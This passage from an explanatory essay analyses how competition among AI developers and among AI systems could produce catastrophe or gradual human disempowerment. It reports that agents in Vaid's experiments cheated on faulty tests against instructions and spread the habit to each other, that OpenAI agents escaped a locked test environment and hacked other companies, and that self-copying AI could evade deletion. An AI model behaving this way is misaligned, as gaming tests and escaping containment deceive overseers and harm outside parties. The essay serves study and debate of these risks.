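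Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral," copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that this danger was getting close. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sets out their case and replies to it.

Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and alter a publicly released model, so control over reproduction is already scattered among many users. Boudry responds that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that people with different preferences are less likely to produce one dominant type. Müller and colleagues also point out that farmers select animals for traits such as milk production, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry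 replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and are as easy to control as ever. The comparison is weak, because a chess program isn't aware that people are running it, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation.

They agree more about what would happen after an escape. Imperfect attempts to delete self-copying AI would leave the systems that were best at evading deletion, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

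### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Experiments on teams of AI agents show that bad behavior can spread without any selection among the agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid instructed the agents not to do this and to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models.

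When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when there were no earlier submissions yet. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not given the sentence.

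Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, the share was 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

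Cheating passed from agent to agent in these experiments, but the population of AI models did not evolve. The models' internal settings stayed fixed, and a cheating agent left no more successors than an honest one. Within one conversation, agents carried the habit to a new task. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record. Agents hardly passed the habit on to successors. When a fresh agent took over a second problem with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if it had seen an empty record. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

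Selection arguably favored the cheat itself for a short time, since agents copied it more often than honest code. To show the selection that Hendrycks fears, an experiment would have to let successful cheats affect which agents developers kept or what they trained the next models on. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would cause lasting misalignment.

The results also give some support to Boudry and Friederich. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat. Developers' choices may explain part of the difference, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

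### What it costs to keep one's values

Hendrycks extends his argument from selfish behavior to values in general. He argues that if AI systems can edit their own goals, those that care about beauty or friendship will lose to those that care only about spreading. He calls this "fitness convergence." The idea resembles Bostrom's fear that competition would remove consciousness and play from an economy of digital minds.

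Carl Shulman, one of the three people behind the 2013 race model, has argued that keeping good values may be only a slight disadvantage in competition, and Christiano has cited the argument. Someone who wants a future full of happy beings has the same reason to gather resources as someone who only wants to expand. Both can invest everything while the competition lasts, and the first can use their share to create happy beings afterward. Christiano generalizes this idea into the strategy-stealing assumption that people with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals.

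Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each could increase its wealth by 10 percent a year. If one group spends a tenth of its annual growth on things it values and the other reinvests everything, the first group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 to about 29 percent in a century. If it spends only a hundredth, its share falls to about 48 percent. If it postpones all such spending until growth ends, its share stays at 50 percent.

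This doesn't help people who have to live on their income in the meantime, and human bodies need air, food and protection that machines can do without. The argument also depends on people being able to get AI systems to hold human values faithfully while competing on their behalf, because people would be too slow to compete themselves. This makes technical alignment more important.

Scruples can also be a disadvantage, because someone who refuses to lie or to threaten civilians can't copy a rival whose success depends on doing so. A rival might also value expansion for its own sake, and waste resources for a little extra speed that nobody else would think worth it. Two groups that both regret such waste could agree to stop it, but a group that enjoys the race has no reason to agree. Its victory would therefore not be a coordination failure in the sense used here, however bad it was for everyone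 else.

### The AI race as one of four causes

In June 2023, three months after his paper on natural selection, Hendrycks published a broader survey with Mazeika and Woodside. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts the dangers by their immediate cause.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen |
| AI race | Environmental | Rivals hurry to hand decisions to AI |
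| Organizational risks | Accidental | A laboratory with poor safety practices causes a disaster |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system pursues goals that nobody gave it |

The race is "environmental" because the pressure comes from the situation that developers and governments are in. It has two branches. In the military branch, states adopt autonomous weapons, automated cyberattacks and faster command systems because they fear that their enemies will. Machines that retaliate at high speed could turn a small incident into a war before anyone intervened. The gamble with autonomous weapons that Hendrycks describes belongs to this branch.

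In the corporate branch of the AI race, companies release products too early and replace workers to keep up with competitors. The survey's historical examples include the Ford Pinto, which Ford rushed to market in the early 1970s with a fuel tank that could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Over a longer period, companies could automate so much that people forget how to manage without AI. The survey uses the natural selection argument here to explain where both branches lead if nobody interrupts them.

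The four sources can combine. For example, a company in a race might spend less on computer security, which would let a thief steal its model and sell it to terrorists. Malicious use would be the immediate cause of an attack, and the race would be an indirect cause. The race therefore fits awkwardly in a list of immediate causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had complained that such lists cover only the last step before a harm, and the 2023 survey corrects this by adding the background conditions as a separate item.

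In some cases the race alone can be dangerous, even when AI systems do as they are told. Automated armies could escalate a war while following their orders, and workers could lose their economic power to obedient machines. The survey argues that AI need not seek power to be dangerous, because people may cede power to it under competitive pressure. Its proposals for this source of risk include safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions, international agreements and public control of the most general AI systems.

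### Sorting risks by who is accountable

The same month, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, short for "a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI." They sort risks by accountability, which means asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together and whether they act deliberately. This gives six types:

1. *Diffusion of responsibility.* Many parties create the technology, and none is uniquely accountable for the harm.
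2. *Bigger than expected.* The creators did not expect the technology to have a large effect.
3. *Worse than expected.* They expected a large effect and thought it would be good.
4. *Willful indifference.* They knew about the harm and allowed it as a side effect of seeking something else, such as profit.
5. *Criminal weaponization.* Criminals use AI to cause harm on purpose.
6. *State weaponization.* A state uses AI in war or to control its population.

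Critch's production web fits the first type, because each company plays only a small part in the result. Both schemes therefore include the structural view of AI risk, but under different headings, since the 2023 survey's category is based on competition and Critch and Russell's is based on the lack of anyone to hold responsible.

The two can diverge widely when a company rushes a release. Suppose a company hears that a rival is about to launch an AI agent for managing electricity grids. It cancels the last month of testing on its own agent and launches first. The agent makes a mistake that cuts off power across a continent, and many people die.

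Under the survey's scheme, the main cause is the AI race, because the company would otherwise have finished its tests. The company's poor safety practices are a second cause, and rogue AI would be a third if the agent had been pursuing its own goal. Under *TASRA*, the classification depends on details that are secondary in the survey's scheme.

| What happened | *TASRA* type |
|---|---|
| Managers sincerely believed the agent was safe | Worse than expected |
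| Managers knew the danger and launched anyway | Willful indifference |
| The company released a small research tool, and grid operators unexpectedly adopted it | Bigger than expected |
| Several companies' agents interacted to cause the blackout, and no one company was responsible | Diffusion of responsibility |

Rivalry may have caused the haste in the first three versions, but *TASRA* classifies the disaster without mentioning rivalry. This is practical because investigators can establish what managers knew more easily than what they would have done without a competitor. This approach also makes it harder for a company to use the race as an excuse. But if investigators blame only the managers, the next managers will face the same rival and the same temptation. Large, predictable penalties would address both concerns, provided they applied to every competitor, as the fine did in the testing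 dilemma.

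## Whether competition has led AI developers to cut safety

The race models, Critch's account of automated firms and Hendrycks's selection argument all assume that competition makes AI developers less careful. If so, companies would seldom accept long delays alone, and they would weaken their safety promises as rivals advanced. Their leaders would also ask for rules that bind everyone, because a rule that slows every company lets each keep its place. All of this happened in 2026, along with some behavior that the assumption does not predict.

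### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its September 2023 safety policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem." In Anthropic's view, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

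This is close to the reasoning in the testing dilemma. But Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen and only looked likely, so it weakened its promise in anticipation, without being forced to by any particular move from a rival.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a separate announcement. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that they were safe but did not show that they were dangerous, and stronger models had come out by the time longer laboratory studies ended. The US government had also shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the planned safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

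These difficulties might have forced Anthropic to pause. A company without rivals would face most of them too, but it could keep its promise and wait. Competition explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

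The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

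A developer that promises to delay only while it is ahead acts like the leader in the 2013 race model, and one that promises to match careful rivals acts like a player in a stag hunt. Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when the race models predict the most danger.

Competition has also improved safety in some cases. In May 2025 Anthropic unilaterally introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, and found the burden reasonable. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top." He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. The practices that spread this way were a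 small burden compared with falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages its competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices.

### Calls for limits on everyone

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

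In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on together, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step that does not slow a company down much. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law might forbid a private pact, so executives have a reason to ask for legislation even if they trust one another.

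*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors and pace frontier development more generally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman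 argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

Competition does not explain the timing of these calls. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. Competition better explains why frightened executives, who could have slowed their own companies first, mostly asked for measures that would take effect only if they applied to everyone. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

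### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for newcomers (VandeHei and Allen). In September he had argued that the laboratories should slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability to discipline them, not a system of official approvals. In October he warned that a bill Anthropic had drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). The draft counted a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a number that more companies will reach as computing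 gets cheaper.

Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

A company trapped in a race and a company seeking protection would both ask for binding rules, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive. The details of Amodei's position help a little, since he opposes a broad ban on stricter state laws and any weakening of companies' liability, both of which a company seeking protection would normally want. Yet he also presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the current ranking. Both motives may be present. A captured rule could still reduce the danger, though it would probably cost small firms more.

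### Restraint without a binding rule

OpenAI's conduct fits the race account less easily. In July 2026 the company revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

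The pauses did not depend on rivals stopping too, so the strictest version of the race account, in which nobody ever slows down alone, is false. But the pauses were short, and a company whose systems are breaking into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment. Those reasons are consistent with the race models, which predict too little concern for harm to outsiders.

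The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows rivals cooperating. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with the president. Two weeks earlier, Basu (2026) had called a consensus on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Reuters reported in December that the safety teams and auditors must be in place by December 31, and that minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027.

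The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. None of the six competitors loses its position by agreeing to it, so the agreement is compatible with a race over speed. The accord would be stronger evidence against the race account if the companies kept to it while a competitor gained by ignoring it. As of early December, neither deadline had passed.

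### Whether the United States and China are racing

American leaders often talk as if the United States and China were in an AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke a race in which it might be overtaken, drawn into a war or left with AI that nobody controls.

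The US and Chinese governments have also been talking. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement recorded this. Such contacts make it easier to negotiate a limit on how fast each country develops AI, but neither has accepted one.

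In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted a country as racing only if its main aim in AI policy was to reach AGI before others. By this strict definition, they did not think a race had begun. In their example, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing still brings a country 1 more whatever its rival does, so the danger of a race does not by itself remove the prisoner's dilemma.

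Their case depends on each country being able to influence the other. With those numbers, a country does better by holding back if racing would raise the chance that its rival races by more than 33 percentage points. The paper uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so their exact values mean little, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how much American racing influences China. People should favor racing if they think China will race regardless, but not if they think it is largely responding to the United States.

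Racing would also waste some of the safety research its supporters rely on. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

### How much rivals speed up development

Every leading developer has competitors, so none of these cases shows how safe the same companies would have been without rivals. Executives also have reason to blame competition for choices they might have made anyway, since that sounds better than admitting that a safeguard was too expensive. The Uber crash doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because pressure to beat other companies was only one of the reasons for turning off the car's brake.

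In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three equal laboratories that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so taking more time helps. A laboratory that reaches the end of this period early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

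| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

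*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The threshold is 0.0825 when *N* is 3, *r* is 0.0025, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half. Laboratories under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because they count the whole hazard and cannot take the prize from one another.

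If one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the common rule achieves, which partly answers Sacks's demand that laboratories simply slow themselves down. The model also suggests why laboratories can accept short pauses. By its formula, a laboratory that arrives two weeks after two rivals that arrive together loses less than one percentage point of its one-in-three chance at the prize. Arriving a year late cuts that chance to 17 percent.

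The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets *κ* so that the laboratories choose to race at that speed. The model therefore assumes a fast race and estimates what a common rule would change. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier. The common rule serves only the laboratories' joint interest, so it leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

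Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power in every row of the table, so the estimate concerns speed and cannot show whether rivals make companies spend less on safety. When Gan raises the share to 25 percent for all three, racing laboratories respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If real companies respond the same way, a growing safety budget would be weak evidence that competition is harmless.

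## Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if the three racing laboratories in Gan's model reached superhuman AI without a catastrophe and every AI system did what its owner asked. This could happen because economies, governments and cultures would stop needing people. The process could begin long before AI becomes superhuman, since it requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor an AI system that plots to take over.

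### Why economies and governments serve people now

The argument consists of six claims:

1. People act on large systems such as economies, states and cultures, and those systems shape people's lives. At present they produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also stay in line because they run on human labor and thought.
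3. If AI supplies the labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread.
6. If all of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to stay alive.

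Kulveit and colleagues put most weight on the dependence in the second claim. Someone who buys a cup of coffee benefits from the work of farmers, truck drivers and baristas, most of whom are only trying to earn a living. The buyer can pay because other people pay for the buyer's work. This arrangement serves people fairly well, though nobody designed it to be kind, because most people are both workers and customers.

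A society's dependence on its members also limits how badly it can treat them. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they have always needed people to grow food, fight and keep records. Regimes that could not meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this protection because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

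### What happens as wages shrink

In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those tasks too.

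Competition gives companies one reason to replace people with AI. Companies can also copy a trained AI system for the price of more computing power, whereas each person takes years to train. They must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people, but not for software. If students and companies expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which makes people less able to compete and speeds up their replacement.

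Wages could rise for years before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a model, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow and then collapse before machines can do everything. In an example with invented numbers, making one product takes 100 hours of work, and people can supply 1,000 hours a day and machines 9,000. On any task that machines can do, an hour of machine work produces as much as an hour of human work.

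| Hours per product that machines can do | Products per day | Pay for an hour of human work, in products | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 80 | 50 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 95 | 100 | 0.01 | 10% |

In the first three rows, human work is the bottleneck. Some machines stand idle, so using one costs almost nothing, and workers receive all the gains. In the last row, the tasks that only people can do take up 500 of their 1,000 hours. In the other 500 they compete with machines, which pulls everyone's pay down to the price of a machine hour. Pay is 80 percent lower than in the third row, and output is twice as high. Adding more machines would raise output further without raising pay.

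Once wages are a small part of the economy, making people comfortable takes much less redistribution than giving them influence. Suppose an economy of 100 pays 60 in wages, then grows to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 5 percent, or 50. The government could restore workers' old income by transferring 10 to them, about 1 percent of what owners of capital receive. Restoring their old 60 percent share of the economy would take a transfer of 550, or 58 percent of what owners receive.

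Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case where people direct a shrinking share of economic activity, even if they are richer than ever. In "absolute disempowerment," people struggle to meet basic needs, though entertainment could remain cheap. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop supplying food because other customers pay better.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that he expects a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. He thinks the frightening phase will begin when land or power runs short. By then, others might consider it selfish for a family to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds.

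### Whether owners would keep control

Tom Davidson makes the main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital. If they do earn wages, those wages will fall to the cost of computing, as Bostrom expected for digital workers. The systems would then have nothing to save. Governments could tax the systems' income at more than 50 percent. People who know nothing about investing could have AI invest for them, just as people now have venture capitalists invest for them. Davidson concludes that a small group of owners would become very powerful, which he considers bad but different from everyone losing power.

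Kulveit replied that owning shares might not protect people for long. During a radical transition, investors may not know which assets will matter. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them. A pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing, while someone with a job can survive losing their savings.

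But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so their story fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power at least as well. For humans to lose all control of wealth, AI systems would have to own it, or its owners would have to lose any say over its use. A reader of Kulveit and colleagues' LessWrong version asked for a single plausible story in which shareholders lose their purchasing power. A co-author replied that the change to watch was AI systems gaining rights, which would probably happen before other protections failed.

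Automated companies might also blur the line between spending and investment. A company could put all its revenue into machines and count that as a business expense, leaving little profit to tax and nothing for its shareholders to spend. Davidson thought this was an interesting way for an economy to shift toward serving machines, though shareholders would have to accept it for years. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep at least a small income forever. He argues only that they would be very vulnerable.

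### When the state stops needing its citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of what governments do for their citizens, including educating them. For example, South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under autocratic rule and became democracies within about two generations.

In the example above, suppose the government takes 30 percent of all income. At first, workers provide 60 percent of its revenue, and it could not survive long if they refused to pay. After the change, they provide 5 percent, and a tax strike would only inconvenience it.

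The closest existing cases are "rentier states," which live on income from oil or other resources. They tax their citizens lightly, use the resource income to keep elites and the army loyal, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a change in where a state's money comes from. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and a fully automated state would not.

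Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that abuses the families they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. AI might also write and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow without its help.

Duvenaud adds a reason for governments to actively restrict freedom. They can tolerate protesters who block roads because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had no work and lived on a universal basic income, campaigning for a bigger payment would be their only way to get ahead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says many citizens would become something like full-time activists. If the total budget were fixed, each group could gain only at another's expense. He admits that the groups might instead persuade the government to increase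 the total.

Voters could object to all this, but Duvenaud doubts that they would have policies to vote for. Candidates would promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, then find those promises hard to keep because of competition from rival countries. This resembles Critch's production web, in which countries with strict rules relax them to keep up. The outcome would be partly a coordination failure, since governments might keep their promises if they could all bind one another.

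### Whether leaders would let go

Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. A few dozen people run the leading countries and companies. Their advisers could warn them, and because the group is small and its members deal with one another repeatedly, they could agree to stop.

Kulveit thinks this misjudges how large institutions work. The person at the top often serves the institution more than it serves them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. If a government's AI systems served the institution, its leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

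One reader objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later monarchs gave way peacefully partly because they knew what happened to those two. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest.

Leaders might also give up power knowingly. Another of the paper's six co-authors imagines a leader accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, because those who wanted to protect the distant future would first have to keep up with the ones who had accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

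Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, companies stop offering truthful AI because honest answers embarrass them, and customers prefer flattery anyway, so soon nobody gets a clear warning. He still guessed that complete disempowerment with aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. People also dispute whether gradual disempowerment is only misalignment under another name.

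Davidson accepts that competition could strip most people of wealth and political influence without anyone planning a coup. Whether an elite of a few dozen people would stay in charge afterward affects the long run, but the disagreement matters less to everyone else, who would have lost their influence either way.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs, art and media. They treat ideas as competing to spread, much as Hendrycks treats AI systems. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold and spread it. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems could also hold and spread ideas, a belief could keep spreading even as its human followers died out.

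"Gradual Disempowerment" gives a small early example of AI helping a piece of culture to reproduce. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. The harm was minor.

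Davidson replies that people with money would still choose what to watch and read, and that others would copy those who flourished as a result. Kulveit thinks this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. As evidence, he points to poor, anonymous social media users who influence the opinions of very rich people. A reader raised a better objection. If the most engaging content takes few resources to make, groups that favor people could match their opponents with only 1 percent of the resources, and people might prefer their message.

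### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that checks and balances may not solve the problem, because the connections that let governments regulate markets and public opinion restrain governments can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. An industry that profits from replacing people could do the same.

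Fixing one system can also make people more dependent on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If machines take most jobs, a government can tax the machines' owners and send everyone a check. But people's income would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Citizens would lose their economic leverage over the state, which would gain leverage over them. Giving officials control over the media to protect people from manipulative AI would create a similar problem.

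Davidson suggests giving people assets instead of checks. The state would tax AI once, hand out the proceeds, and require everyone to invest the money and spend only the returns. This would reduce the government's hold over people, because it could not cut their income by changing the next year's budget. But a government that no longer feared its citizens could still confiscate the assets.

He also asked why the three systems would not reinforce one another in a good direction, given that they start out in fairly good shape. In a reply, one of the six said that the loop could run either way, and that the most worrying version begins with culture, when people come to believe that it is good to hand over power to AI quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post, complains that readers often accept the economic argument and then avoid its implications for the state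 and culture. Kulveit and colleagues describe mild and severe outcomes for all three systems:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People live well but direct a shrinking share of resources | People cannot afford land, energy or food |
| **State** | Elections continue, but AI systems write and apply most of the law | The state treats people as a threat or an inconvenience |
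| **Culture** | Human art thrives at the margins, as many Indigenous cultures do in North America | Machines make culture for one another and manage people's behavior |

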